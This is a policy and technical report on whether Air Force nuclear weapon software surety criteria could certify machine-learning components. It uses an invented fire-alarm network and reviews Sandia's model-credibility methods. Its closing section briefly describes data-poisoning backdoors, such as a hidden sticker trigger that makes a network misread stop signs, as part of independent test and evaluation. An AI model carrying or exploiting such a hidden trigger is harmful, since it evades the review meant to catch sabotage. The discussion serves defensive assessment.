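# Certifying machine-learning components for nuclear weapon systems: proposed surety criteria

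## How nuclear weapon software is certified today

Nuclear surety is the United States government's term for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. It covers measures against accidents, such as those that prevent a nuclear explosion if an aircraft carrying a bomb catches fire, and measures against theft, sabotage and any use that the President has not ordered. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a public Department of Defense handbook, states that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and must never detonate in any other setting or for any other reason. Sandia, the national laboratory that integrates the parts of each US weapon, shortens this to "always/never". *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of nuclear command systems for the Federation of American Scientists, calls the first requirement positive control and the second negative control.

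Two departments share the work. The Department of Energy, through its National Nuclear Security Administration, is responsible for the warheads. The Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, holds the finished weapons and operates the aircraft and missiles that carry them. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026) requires the two departments to carry out surety work jointly throughout each weapon's life. Some of the governing policy is secret, including the top-level presidential directive, but the Air Force's criteria for software are public.

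### The four surety standards

Software certification starts from four short standards. Their current wording is in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), an instruction numbered DoDI 3150.02. In plain words, there must be measures to:

1. stop a weapon from producing any nuclear yield if it is in an accident or a crew jettisons it;
2. stop anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon without an order from competent authority;
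3. stop those same steps from happening by mistake, in normal conditions and in any credible abnormal environment (conditions such as fire, impact or lightning, in which a weapon must stay safe though it need not work);
4. stop unauthorised access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to any of those steps.

Prearming sets up a weapon so that the later steps can start the detonation sequence. Arming readies it to fire on a signal from the fuze.

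All four standards use the verb "prevent", which the Department of Defense defines as minimising the possibility of an event, without guaranteeing that it will never happen. The instruction gives no figure for how small the remaining possibility must be.

Officials reissued the instruction in December 2024, citing digital threats. Deborah Rosenblum, a senior acquisition official, said in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had not substantively changed since 1960. The fourth standard changed most; it previously required only "adequate security". The new wording takes effect only as the department and the services revise their own rules to match, which is slow. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), the policy directive that implements the instruction, still cites a Defense Department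 safety manual from 2014.

Neither the instruction nor the Air Force directive mentions artificial intelligence or machine learning. The instruction refers to "emerging and disruptive" technology, but chiefly as a threat to assess, alongside cyberattack and supply-chain tampering. Congress addressed AI directly in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Hays quotes a policy statement in the act that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The statement sets out a principle but includes no test that an engineer could apply.

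### One program's route to certification

The detailed rules for software are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119), published in 2020 and amended in 2022. The manual applies to any software that handles data used to target, prearm, arm, launch, release, authorise, monitor or make safe a nuclear weapon. It defines software broadly, to include scripts, configuration files and data files that affect what the weapon system does, as well as logic designs loaded into programmable chips. The Department of Energy qualifies the software in its own equipment, and the National Security Agency certifies its own codes and algorithms.

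A bomber, for example, carries a program that reads the switch the crew use to consent to prearming a bomb, and passes that consent on towards the weapon. The office that runs the bomber programme appoints one organisation to write the software and another to verify it. The verifier must be independent of the developer in management, finances and technical work, and the two may not belong to the same company. The developer may not hire a former verifier for the same programme until three years or one full release cycle have passed, whichever is longer. Verifiers sign nondisclosure agreements and may not tell the developer how they test. These rules are meant to stop a developer from learning the tests and writing code that passes them but also does something else.

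The programme office first traces the Critical Signals, which are the actions or messages that help to authorise, prearm, arm, launch, release or make safe a nuclear weapon. Under the Department of the Air Force's scheme, every such signal begins with human intent, the deliberate act of an authorised person, and ends in a physical effect on the weapon system. The analysis lists each component in between, what it could do to the signal, and what protects the signal from it. A component has an impact on the signal only if it can interpret the signal, or can alter it in a way that the receiver would not detect and that could trigger a critical function or keep the weapon from returning to a safe state. A converter that passes on an encrypted message it cannot read therefore has no safety impact, but the program behind the consent switch does, because it determines whether the crew have consented.

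Several design rules follow from human intent. The software needs two distinct human affirmations that nobody could give by accident before the final irreversible step of launch or release. A single action must be enough to withdraw consent. Designers should avoid any arrangement in which a person has to act to prevent something, such as a system that prearms a weapon automatically unless the operator throws a switch. Software may, however, send a command to make the weapon safe on its own when it detects a failure, because the Air Force treats human intent as implicit in a safing command.

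That exception reflects an asymmetry found throughout the manual. If the crew give consent and the program fails to pass it on, the weapon does not work, which the Air Force classes as a reliability problem, not a safety problem. But if the program fails to pass on a withdrawal of consent, the weapon stays prearmed against the crew's will, which is a safety failure. Certification under DAFMAN 91-119 therefore mostly concerns the "never" half of always/never.

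Next, the verifiers derive safety objectives from the requirements that the certification plan assigns to the software, derive detailed safety requirements from those objectives, and write a procedure to check each detailed requirement. For the consent switch, an objective might be that withdrawing consent always cancels prearming. A requirement under it might be that the program sends the cancelling message within a set time after the switch moves back, and the procedure would test whether it does. The verifiers document the links in both directions, so that every objective has a requirement and every requirement traces to an objective. The Air Force Safety Center's nuclear weapons safety branch approves the plan before the work starts.

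How deep the work goes depends on which of three kinds of verification the branch demands:

- Cross-check analysis (in full, Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, or NSCCA) is the strictest. The team confirms that the software does what it should and also that it does nothing else, and it looks for deliberate sabotage as well as honest mistakes.
- The Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation, or NSATE, is also the work of an independent team, which checks that the software meets its safety requirements but assumes that any faults are accidental.
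- Nuclear Safety Regression Testing is selective retesting after an update to software that does not itself affect Critical Signals. The developer may do it.

Software that starts, affects or validates a Critical Signal should go through cross-check analysis, and so should anything that shares a memory partition with such software. The consent program falls under cross-check analysis. Components that supply navigation data or carry targeting data within the aircraft or missile generally get the technical evaluation.

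The team then evaluates the software at the level of its source code, as the Department of the Air Force directs. The Department asks that all the code be "intelligible and easily audited", including code that another program generated. Design documents and models can help, but they cannot be the sole basis of the evaluation. For cross-check analysis, the team must establish that the system performs only authorised functions, only when it has authorisation, "and nothing else". Testing alone could hardly establish this, because no list of tests covers every input. A reviewer can establish much of it by reading every branch of the program and checking that none allows unauthorised behaviour.

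The Air Force manual's general guidance is that analysis and inspection suit most requirements, but that running the software is more likely to expose anomalous behaviour, particularly in complex systems. The team therefore also tests the software with data that represent real operational use. The final round of testing must take place on production-equivalent hardware running the production software, or on a demonstrably equivalent simulation.

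The verifiers also check that the delivered program was built from the source code they read. They obtain the compiler (the tool that turns source code into machine instructions) and their other tools independently of the developer, rebuild the program from source, and compare the result bit for bit with the developer's version. Only the certified configuration may later go into service, and another bit-for-bit comparison can confirm that the software in the aircraft matches it.

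Any fault the team finds goes into a discrepancy report, which must not reveal the test that exposed it. Apparent sabotage is reported directly to the Safety Center. Once the developer has dealt with every discrepancy that affects safety, the Safety Center can certify the design, and the program is added to the Air Force's Master Nuclear Certification List.

This process ties individual bits unusually closely to a one-sentence standard. The verifiers' reports go to the Safety Center and not to the public, so outsiders can describe the method in detail but have little basis for estimating how many serious faults it catches or misses.

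The criteria are under revision. Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, described a three-day conference where more than 80 specialists worked on a new edition, partly to keep up with emerging technology and cyber requirements. Segura does not mention AI. Catanach (2025), in *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write*, reported that the conference took place in June 2025 and that the new edition was due before the end of that year. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications site still carried the 2020 edition with its 2022 amendments.

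### What a reviewer can read in a trained network

A learned component is a part of a system that behaves according to numerical weights fitted to data, rather than instructions a programmer wrote. Engineers use learned components mainly for tasks where nobody can write down the instructions, such as telling a vehicle from a deer in a camera image.

Suppose a weapon storage vault needs a fire alarm. A sensor reports the air temperature in degrees Celsius and how far it has risen in the past minute. The alarm should sound above 60 degrees, or when the air has warmed by more than 10 degrees in a minute. A programmer can write that as one line:

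```
if temperature > 60 or rise > 10, sound the alarm
```

A reviewer can check this line against the requirement word by word. Both limits are there, joined by "or". At exactly 60 degrees the alarm stays silent, which matches "above 60". If the site meant "60 or more", the review is the time to find out. The reviewer can also see that no third condition can silence the alarm and that no combination of readings will produce an unexpected result.

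The other way is to train a small neural network. The engineer collects past readings, each with a label for fire or no fire, and chooses a form of calculation with some adjustable numbers in it, the weights. These start at random values. A training program runs the readings through the calculation, measures how far the answers are from the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Suppose that it ends here (the numbers are invented, but the form is standard):

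```
A =  0.11 × temperature + 0.06 × rise − 5.9    (if negative, use 0)
B = −0.01 × temperature + 0.43 × rise − 3.1    (if negative, use 0)
sound the alarm if 1.3 × A + 0.9 × B − 1.0 is above 0
```

In a vault at a steady 65 degrees, A is 1.25 and B is 0. The final sum is about 0.6, and the alarm sounds. At a steady 20 degrees, A and B are both 0, the sum is −1.0, and the alarm stays silent. So far the network's output matches the written rule.

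The reviewer can read all the arithmetic and all nine weights here, and a bit-for-bit comparison would confirm that the fielded copy holds the same weights. But neither 60 nor 10 appears as a limit. The reviewer has to use algebra to find out when the alarm sounds, which for a steady temperature is at about 60.6 degrees.

The same algebra reveals a worse fault. Suppose sprinklers have just cooled the vault from 105 degrees to 75. The rise is −30, A is 0.55, B is 0, and the final sum is about −0.3, so the alarm stays silent. The written rule would have sounded it. The fault comes from the 0.06 in the first line, which lets a falling temperature cancel out a high one. No programmer chose that number, and if the air was warming in every fire in the training records, the data gave training no reason to correct it. The reviewer could also read those records and the training program, but neither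 specifies how the finished network handles a kind of reading missing from the records.

With nine weights, a patient reviewer can still work out everything the network does, because A and B can each be zero or positive, which makes at most four cases. But with enough inputs, each additional unit like A or B can double the number of cases. Fifty units allow up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion, even if many never occur in practice, and networks that interpret images are far larger than that. A reviewer can inspect the text of such a network just as they can the text of the alarm rule, but reading it tells them almost nothing about what the component will do. If such a component were ever to sit near a Critical Signal, reviewers would need other evidence to stand in for reading the code.

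## What the Air Force software criteria would require of a neural network

DAFMAN 91-119 does not mention machine learning, neural networks or artificial intelligence. Its second attachment, added in 2022, covers only continuous delivery, the practice of releasing software in frequent small updates. Applying the criteria to a trained network therefore requires inference from clauses written for ordinary programs. The Air Force Safety Center's nuclear weapons safety branch determines which requirements apply to a given system, and it could read some of them differently than this report does.

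A network fits under the manual most easily if engineers have frozen its weights, so that it no longer learns in service, and if it runs on fixed hardware. The nine-weight fire alarm meets both conditions and is small enough to check against the clauses by hand.

### Systems inside and outside the manual

The manual's broad definition of software, in paragraph 2.1.1.1, also includes "external parameters" and "ladder logic files". Ladder logic is a notation for industrial controllers. A file holds the rules, and a general-purpose controller carries them out. A neural network works in much the same way: a general-purpose program reads a file of weights and does the arithmetic. The weights are parameters in the ordinary sense and determine the output, so they appear to count as software.

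The network's function then determines how strictly it must be verified. If the fire alarm calls people to put out the fire, it helps to protect weapons from an abnormal environment "with human interaction", and it would presumably get the technical evaluation (NSATE). If it starts the sprinklers itself and nothing else protects the weapons from fire, it would need cross-check analysis. A network that compares a camera image with a stored map to confirm that a weapon is near its target before fuzing is enabled would also need cross-check analysis, because the Air Force classes that confirmation as a Critical Signal.

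The manual does not seem to cover most of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the warning sensors, networks and procedures through which a government directs its nuclear forces. A neural network might, for example, detect missile launches in infrared satellite images. Its report goes to officers, who brief the President, who may give an order that crews carry out. A Critical Signal begins only when an authorised person acts to engage a weapon function, near the end of that chain. A false report at the start could contribute to a catastrophic decision, yet the network would have handled none of the data that the manual lists. The same reasoning applies to decision-support software that sets out options for a commander. The Department of the Air Force's January 2026 policy directive supports this reading. It defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon and a means of delivering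 it, together with specialised support equipment, facilities, procedures and personnel. Warning satellites do not fit easily into that definition.

Under the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), missile launch control centres are part of the missile weapon system. The companion manual on system design, which the Department of the Air Force (2023) amended by memorandum, requires that no single operator of a ground-launched missile system be able to transmit the authorisation and launch command. Software in the launch control centres handles launch data directly, so the software criteria should apply to these last links of NC3.

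The Air Force explicitly exempts aircraft mission-planning software from nuclear safety certification, because it considers that the operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. A neural network that proposed aim points on a planning computer would apparently be exempt too, as long as a person entered the result.

Functions outside the manual may still come under other rules. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, describes a 2020 US Strategic Command instruction that treats NC3 as a testable system and gives its command and control procedures a numerical reliability, which measures how often they work. Measuring this does not require anyone to establish what a piece of software could do wrong, which is the purpose of the surety criteria.

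### Clauses a frozen network could meet

Many of the manual's requirements concern how a program uses memory, time and hardware. A frozen network does well on these, in some respects better than an ordinary program, because it performs the same steps for every input.

| Paragraph | Requirement | How a frozen network could comply |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 | The software cannot modify its own instructions | Training has ended, and the weights sit in read-only memory |
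| 9.2.5 | The program uses the same static memory map at every run | Each layer has a fixed size, so each weight has a fixed address |
| 8.15.5 | The program allocates no memory after start-up | The engineers can reserve all the memory in advance |
| 8.15.4 | Recursion has a limit | A network that passes data straight from input to output has no recursion |
| 8.16.1 | Software that cancels a Critical Signal or issues a safing command meets its deadlines in the worst case | The number of multiplications is the same for every input |
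| 9.2.2 | Developers use a mature standard language, specifically Ada, C or C++ | A short C program can do the arithmetic |
| 8.3.3 | Only the certified configuration goes into service | A bit-for-bit comparison can include the weights file |

Large networks usually run on graphics processors, which split each sum among many cores. If the order of the additions varies from run to run, rounding can change the last digits of the result and occasionally reverse a borderline answer. Paragraph 8.16.2 excludes "runtime allocation of processors or cores" and any algorithm that uses random execution from software that cancels Critical Signals or issues safing commands. The Air Force also rules out just-in-time compilation, which some machine-learning tools use, and bars general-purpose computers from components that affect Critical Signals. A compliant network would therefore need a dedicated processor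 with a fixed schedule, which would probably limit its size.

Freezing the weights also has a drawback, because each retraining produces new software. Nuclear critical software means components that can affect a Critical Signal or block a safing command. The Air Force does not allow continuous delivery of these components and will not certify them one at a time, so new weights for a critical network would require recertifying the whole release. Developers may update other software continuously, but only if the critical software takes no input from it. A network retrained every month could therefore receive status data from the critical software over a one-way link, but could not send anything back.

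### Clauses a network could meet without serving their purpose

Programs must not contain unused code, partly because code that never runs in testing might do something unwanted in service. The manual's preferred check is statement coverage, in which testers run the program on enough inputs to execute every statement. In an ordinary program, testers would find a hidden branch that responds only to one rare input because no test would have reached its statements.

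A neural network has hardly any branches for tests to miss. In the fire alarm, testers can execute every statement, including the one that sounds the alarm, with just two readings, a steady 20 degrees and a steady 65 degrees. Coverage is then 100 per cent, but neither reading reveals the sprinkler fault, which lies in a number that the program uses on every run. A network with millions of weights could reach full coverage almost as quickly, even if some of those weights affected the output only for an input that the testers never thought of.

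Input checks have a similar problem. Under paragraph 8.13.5, software must validate data from equipment that the Air Force has not itself certified, such as environmental sensors, and must check that each value is valid. In the sprinkler case, 75 degrees and a fall of 30 are both valid readings, but the training records lacked that combination, and a check on each value separately would accept it.

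The fault-detection rules do not help either. They require software to detect faults that could affect a Critical Signal and respond by going to a safe state. But when the fire alarm network fails to sound the alarm at 75 degrees, an error handler has no fault to detect, because the memory is intact, the program meets its deadline and every multiplication is correct.

Verifiers can rebuild an ordinary program from source to confirm that the fielded copy was made from the code they read. For a network, they could do this with the small program that performs the arithmetic, but the weights have no source code. Comparing the weights file with a copy of it would show only that the two match. The verifiers could instead repeat the training from the original records, with the same random starting values and the same order of additions, and check whether they get identical weights. A match would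 be good evidence that nobody had altered the weights after training, but it would trace the weights only to a collection of records, not to a description of what the network should do.

### Clauses a network would fail

Four clauses are much harder to satisfy, and they are the ones closest to the purpose of code review.

Under paragraph 4.4.3.1, source code should be intelligible and easy to audit. If weights count as software, a file of a million weights fails this requirement on a plain reading. Because the clause uses "should", it might on its own leave the safety branch some discretion, but the other three clauses use "shall".

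Paragraph 8.2.1.1 requires developers to trace safety requirements down to the lowest unit of the software, "typically the function or procedure". In the written alarm rule, the requirement to sound above 60 degrees traces to the words `temperature > 60`. In the network, the limit for a steady temperature comes out of four weights together:

```
(5.9 + 1.0 / 1.3) / 0.11 = 60.6 degrees
```

Changing any of the four weights moves the limit, so the requirement for that limit traces to all of them. The weight of 1.0 also helps set how fast the temperature must rise to trigger the alarm, so it traces to more than one requirement. In a large network, nearly every weight may affect nearly every requirement. A developer could fill in a traceability table by linking each requirement to the entire weights file, but a reviewer would learn nothing from it.

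Paragraph 8.2.7 requires a hierarchical design, in which the developer has broken the software down by function and limited how the parts interact. The fire alarm only resembles such a design. A reviewer might label A "temperature" and B "rise" because those are the inputs they mainly respond to, but A also contains 0.06 × rise, and that link silences the alarm after the sprinklers run. This fault is the kind of interaction the clause is meant to control.

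An engineer could try to comply by removing both cross-links before training, so that A receives only temperature and B only the rise. With the other weights unchanged, the alarm would then sound at 75 degrees after the sprinklers. It would still break the written rule in some cases, such as sounding at 58 degrees with a rise of 9, because moderate values of A and B add up. Removing the links is still an improvement, and it suggests designers can make some networks easier to review. It works because somebody already knew that temperature and rise should be separate functions. Nobody has a comparable list of functions and permitted interactions for a network that recognises terrain in camera images. If they had one, they could have written the program in the usual way.

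Paragraph 4.6.4 is the "and nothing else" requirement of cross-check analysis. A reviewer could meet it for the fire alarm by checking every case, but not for a network that interprets images. Mathematical proofs can establish some properties of larger networks, but each proof needs an exact statement of the behaviour it rules out. The programme office must also give the verifiers enough information to determine compliance "conclusively", and it is hard to see what documents would let them do so for a large network.

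### Deterministic does not mean intelligible

Engineers can make a frozen neural network on fixed hardware deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time because it picks its words partly at random, but engineers can turn this randomness off. People often object that machine learning in critical systems is unpredictable, and this variation is one of two things they can mean. The manual has rules about determinism, including a general one that coding standards should mandate deterministic execution, but as the table suggests, careful engineering can satisfy them.

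A program is intelligible if a reviewer can work out from its text what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried, which determinism does not guarantee. The fire alarm network is deterministic, and it stays silent after the sprinklers every time. Determinism lets testers reproduce the failure exactly, and it keeps a passed test valid for that exact input, but testers cannot use it to predict how the network will handle a similar input.

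The reverse case makes the point clearer. Suppose that a training program may adjust only two numbers, the limits in the written alarm rule, and that it settles on this:

```
if temperature > 59.4 or rise > 10.3, sound the alarm
```

Training, not a programmer, also produced these limits, but a reviewer can compare each with the requirement and see that the second is slightly too lax. Nothing in the manual seems to bar such a rule because its numbers came from training. If a developer had a language model write the alarm program in C, the Air Force would presumably treat the result as auto-generated code, which verifiers would have to read like any other code. The obstacle for neural networks is that reviewers cannot read the finished product or trace it to requirements, even if all randomness is removed.

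### The argument that weights are data

A developer could reply that this misapplies the manual because the software is only the short program that multiplies and adds, which reviewers can read, trace and check for hidden branches. On this view, the weights are data, like a table of air densities or a digital map, and nobody requires a functional breakdown of a map.

Some of the manual's wording supports the reply. The intelligibility clause refers to source code, and the memory rules distinguish program code from variables and constants. In software updates for certain test equipment, changing constants that affect only the limits of a test does not by itself require a new technical evaluation.

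The manual's definition of software would include a neural network's weights, because it lists parameters and data files that affect a weapon system's actions alongside ladder logic. The manual's parent instruction, the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), also defines critical software as applications "and associated data". That definition is less decisive, because it covers data that could cause a Critical Signal to go wrong "if not properly protected". The manual's rules for transporting such data concern encryption and tamper detection, so a weights file could meet them without anyone understanding it.

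The "nothing else" clause is better read as covering what the system does, whatever its parts are called. The same arithmetic program can sound a fire alarm or tell a vehicle from a deer, depending on the weights it loads and the size of its layers. Certifying only the program would show only that it multiplies correctly. The comparison with maps and tables also fails, because their entries can be checked individually. A surveyor can check the height of one hill on a map, and an engineer can check one test limit against the specification, but no outside fact would show whether the 0.06 in the fire alarm network is right.

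So the reply seems weak for any network whose output could affect a Critical Signal. But the manual does contain one precedent for accepting evidence of behaviour in place of a restriction. Flash memory wears out, and some devices spread the wear by moving data from one physical address to another. The Air Force forbids this for data that can directly affect software near a Critical Signal, unless the translation between addresses is "fully testable" and the developer tests every possible combination. A small network could meet a similar standard. If the fire alarm's sensor reports whole degrees, with temperatures from −40 to 160 and changes from −100 to 100, there are 201 × 201 = 40,401 possible inputs. A computer could run them all in well under a second and list every case where the network departs from the written rule. This approach quickly fails as inputs grow. There are about 10^24,082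 possible grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, and there is no written rule to compare the network's answers with.

### Deviations and the next edition

A programme office that cannot comply with a requirement, or is unsure whether it can, should seek a deviation. In the parent instruction, the Department of the Air Force describes a deviation as a specific departure that an office requests out of operational necessity, for "strategic and compelling reasons".

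The programme manager can start with a memorandum that describes the conflicts with the criteria, their effect on surety and the compensatory measures, which are extra steps to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The command that operates the weapon notes whether it supports the request. The Safety Center's Weapons Safety Division then decides whether the programme office must comply, obtain a deviation, or start changes to the system or the rules. A neural network would probably need deviations from the traceability, functional breakdown and "nothing else" requirements. The division would have to consider these together, because the Air Force requires compensatory measures whenever two or more deviations combine to create a vulnerability.

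A deviation also changes the evidence that the developer must provide. The Air Force accepts full compliance with its design criteria as adequate rigour and requires no further risk calculation. If an office relies on alternative measures, it must produce a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the lifetime probability of an adverse nuclear event with its severity. The probability scale runs from one in ten down to one in a trillion. The total risk may not exceed "high", which is below three other categories: very high, extreme and existential.

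For the fire alarm, part of the assessment might multiply three probabilities. Suppose that the chance of a serious vault fire during the system's life is 1 in 100, and that the network misses 1 serious fire in 100 (both figures are invented). The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) requires that a warhead's chance of a premature nuclear detonation not exceed one in a million per credible accident. Together, these figures put the chance of a missed fire causing such a detonation at no more than one in ten billion, mostly because of the warhead's own design. The calculation for scattered nuclear material, which the Air Force also counts as a nuclear consequence, would be less reassuring, because the same Energy Department order asks for design features that reduce the danger but sets no numerical limit. The one-in-a-million limit also would not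 cover a network that could itself send a false arming signal, since it applies only before the weapon receives the inputs that enable it.

In each case someone has to supply a believable failure probability for the network, and DAFMAN 91-119 gives no method for estimating one. It instructs developers to define acceptable rates for transient and recoverable faults, but a wrong answer from a correctly running network is neither kind of fault. A deviation is therefore a legal way around code review, but it raises a statistical question that code review largely avoids.

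The remaining option is to change the criteria, which the Air Force is already revising. Segura reported that the revision was partly meant to give acquisition programmes more flexibility in development. According to the Department of the Air Force's summary, the March 2026 amendment to the nuclear certification instruction mostly concerned web links, references and a new tool for tracking submissions.

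## What laboratories and policy institutes have proposed

Since about 2020, the US nuclear weapons laboratories have published methods for evaluating machine-learning models, and policy institutes have published proposals for managing AI in nuclear command systems. None of these documents sets surety certification criteria for learned components. Sandia comes closest, with a method for grading how much to trust a model's predictions, but it built the method for models that engineers consult at their desks. The laboratories may hold stricter criteria in classified documents, though they mention none in their public reports.

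### Three uses of AI that need different evidence

People who write about AI and nuclear weapons often do not distinguish between AI that helps design or inspect weapons, AI in NC3, and AI inside certified weapon software.

The laboratories use AI most openly in design. An official named Beck told a congressional committee in written answers that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) uses AI to maintain and modernise every warhead in the current stockpile (The Washington Times, 2025). NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that engineers took from design to flight testing much faster than usual with help from AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. Sandia engineers are working on an assistant that corrects missing parameters and formatting errors in digital part designs (Sandia Lab News, 2026). In all these cases, engineers can check the result by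 other means before anything goes into a weapon.

Inspection needs more care because the network's output may become the evidence that a part is sound. A network that passed a cracked part of a safety device would weaken surety even though it never ran inside a weapon. *Machine Learning (ML) Infrastructure and Applied Research for Nuclear Deterrence* (Smith, 2019) described a Sandia project that runs neural networks on CT scans of finished weapon components. Manufacturers often accept parts by the lot, testing a sample and inferring the quality of the rest. Sandia wanted to accept each part individually. A network would label billions of points in the scan, and engineers would then simulate how that part would perform. By 2019 the networks could find gross defects, but finding fine ones was still a research problem. Another network, trained on sound parts, flagged anything it could not reproduce,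 which helps with defects too rare to supply training examples.

Computers have long processed warning data in NC3, and some of the newer tools learn from data. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, gives the example of Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture for the command that watches for attacks on North America. An error in Pathfinder could mislead the people who advise the President, but it would not by itself arm a weapon.

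AI inside certified weapon software could be, for example, a neural network in the program behind a bomber's consent switch, or in the part of a weapon that confirms it is near its target. The public record contains no example of such a network in service. Of the three uses, only this one clearly falls under DAFMAN 91-119, and almost nobody has written about it.

### How Sandia grades the credibility of a model

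Sandia's research on trusted AI grew out of a rapid increase in AI projects. *Sandia's Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative* (Feddema, 2021) reports that AI figured significantly in 80 of the laboratory's internally funded projects in fiscal year 2020 and in 126 the year after. The nuclear deterrence problem it lists is detecting counterfeit and ageing parts, for which there was very little data. It also lists as an open question whether any guarantees would allow AI to be used in high-consequence decisions.

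To answer questions like that, Sandia adapted a method it already had for simulations. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, so the laboratories depend heavily on computer models to assess weapons. In 2007 Sandia researchers published the Predictive Capability Maturity Model, a method for collecting evidence about whether to believe a simulation. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) gives the fullest public account of how the method applies to machine learning.

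The team first states what decision the model will inform. The more serious the decision, and the more it rests on the model, the higher the level of maturity the model must reach. The team then gathers evidence in six categories, submits it to peer review, and reports the prediction with plausible bounds. Each category has its own description of each level. For the treatment of uncertainty, the original levels for simulations run as follows:

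| Level | Typical use | Evidence about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Early scoping studies | Judgement only |
| 1 | Support for design | Informal studies of which inputs matter, with many strong assumptions |
| 2 | Support for qualifying a part | Numerical studies of most inputs, some strong assumptions, some peer review |
| 3 | Decisions based on the model, such as certification | Comprehensive studies, no significant assumptions, independent peer review |

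Some of the six categories had to change for machine learning. Oldfield (2023), in *Scientific ML for National Security*, explains that engineers verify a simulation by asking whether it solves its equations correctly, and a learned model does not start from equations. Sandia also replaced a category about the geometry of the simulated object with one about the training data. Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* puts the new categories as plain questions. The fire alarm network makes a convenient test case for them, although Sandia has not used this example:

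1. *Do the data represent the conditions of use?* They do not. The training records contain no hot vault that is cooling, so a reviewer who knew about the sprinklers could spot the gap before running the network.
2. *Does the model respect what experts know?* One thing experts know is that, for the same rise, a hotter vault is never safer. The network breaks this rule. If the air has warmed by 10.5 degrees in a minute, the alarm sounds in a vault at 0 degrees (the final sum is about 0.27) but stays silent in a vault at 40 degrees (about −0.09).
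3. *Is the code correct?* Yes. The program multiplies and adds as it should.
4. *Can the team explain the results to the people who will use them?* In part. The team can derive the limit of 60.6 degrees for a steady temperature, but would struggle to give a reason for each weight.
5. *Do the predictions match real outcomes that the team kept out of training?* Probably, if those outcomes came from the same kind of fires. This check would then miss the sprinkler fault.
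6. *Which uncertainties can the team reduce?* It can reduce its ignorance about cooling vaults by collecting more records. More records would not remove random noise in the sensor.

The method could catch both the sprinkler fault and the easily overlooked temperature fault, but only because somebody thought to ask about sprinklers and hotter vaults. Nobody could list all the equivalent questions for a network that recognises terrain, and the method has no step for finding questions the reviewers missed.

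At level 3, "certification" means that officials certify a weapon based partly on a simulation. The simulation handles no Critical Signals, and people read its output before acting on it. Level 3 therefore falls short of surety certification, because a learned model could reach it without any evidence that it would never send an unauthorised arming message.

The levels also depend on judgement, since reviewers have to decide which assumptions are "significant". Goode, Acquesta and colleagues present this as deliberate in *Evaluating the Maturity Level of Scientific Machine Learning Explainability*, a Sandia poster from March 2025. Under the scheme, a team must meet the requirement but may choose its method. That is sensible in a young field, but two panels could grade the same model differently. The levels for explainability, which were still in draft at the time, would let a team use a model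 that nobody can read if it gives its reasons. The team would also have to check its explanations, because methods that explain a network's answers only approximate what the network does. The Air Force asks for intelligible code, so a good reason for using unintelligible weights might not satisfy it.

### What Sandia has published from using the method

The application closest to weapons is stockpile surveillance, the examination of weapons and parts for signs of ageing. *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2021) describes a project to classify devices by their electrical waveforms in non-destructive tests. The team looks for the waveform features that best separate the classes and uses them to judge whether the training data are good enough. It then separates the uncertainty in each prediction into noise and model uncertainty, so that it can spend its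 limited testing budget on the model uncertainty. *AI for Security* (Oldfield, 2022) shows the same workflow and a plan to build it into Dakota, Sandia's software for analysing uncertainty. Neither source gives an error rate, and Oldfield labels the waveform as notional.

Acquesta's worked example is a model of an epidemic. Its equations describe how people move between groups such as the susceptible and the infected, but they omit some factors that affect the spread of disease, so a neural network learns a correction from case data. Acquesta points out that the correction can make the model more realistic but adds uncertainty about the network's weights, structure and numerical errors. Training can get stuck at a poor fit, so a trained network may be inaccurate even though a well-known theorem guarantees that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range.

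Acquesta describes a five-year goal of moving "towards a trusted AI certification process" and acknowledges that many problems remain. Acquesta divides Sandia's needs into scientific modelling and sensor-driven uses, and considers the method a more natural fit for scientific modelling. This problem matters especially for weapon software. Fire alarms and cameras that confirm targets are both sensor-driven, so the method fits worst where a learned component would most resemble part of a weapon.

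### Independent assessment of a learned component

Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), a separate group at Sandia, propose in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* that an independent team examine the computers and data stores that support an embedded component, how well the component performs, and how well it withstands deliberate attack. The article, published in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association, addresses high-consequence systems in general.

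To assess performance, the team uses statistical tests to compare the training data with data from where the system will operate. It checks how the developer split the data between training and evaluation, since a careless split can make a model look better than it is. It measures performance separately for important groups of inputs that the data may underrepresent. It also tries to reproduce the developer's results and estimates how quickly performance will decline as real conditions diverge from the training data.

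To test for attacks, the team tries inputs altered to fool the network and looks for signs of tampering with the training data. In one published experiment, a network learned to misread any stop sign that carried a particular sticker. This hidden trigger resembles the sabotage that cross-check analysis is meant to find, but it is not in any line of code. Smith, Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that defences against such attacks have had limited success. A team that finds no hidden trigger therefore has weak grounds for concluding that there is none.

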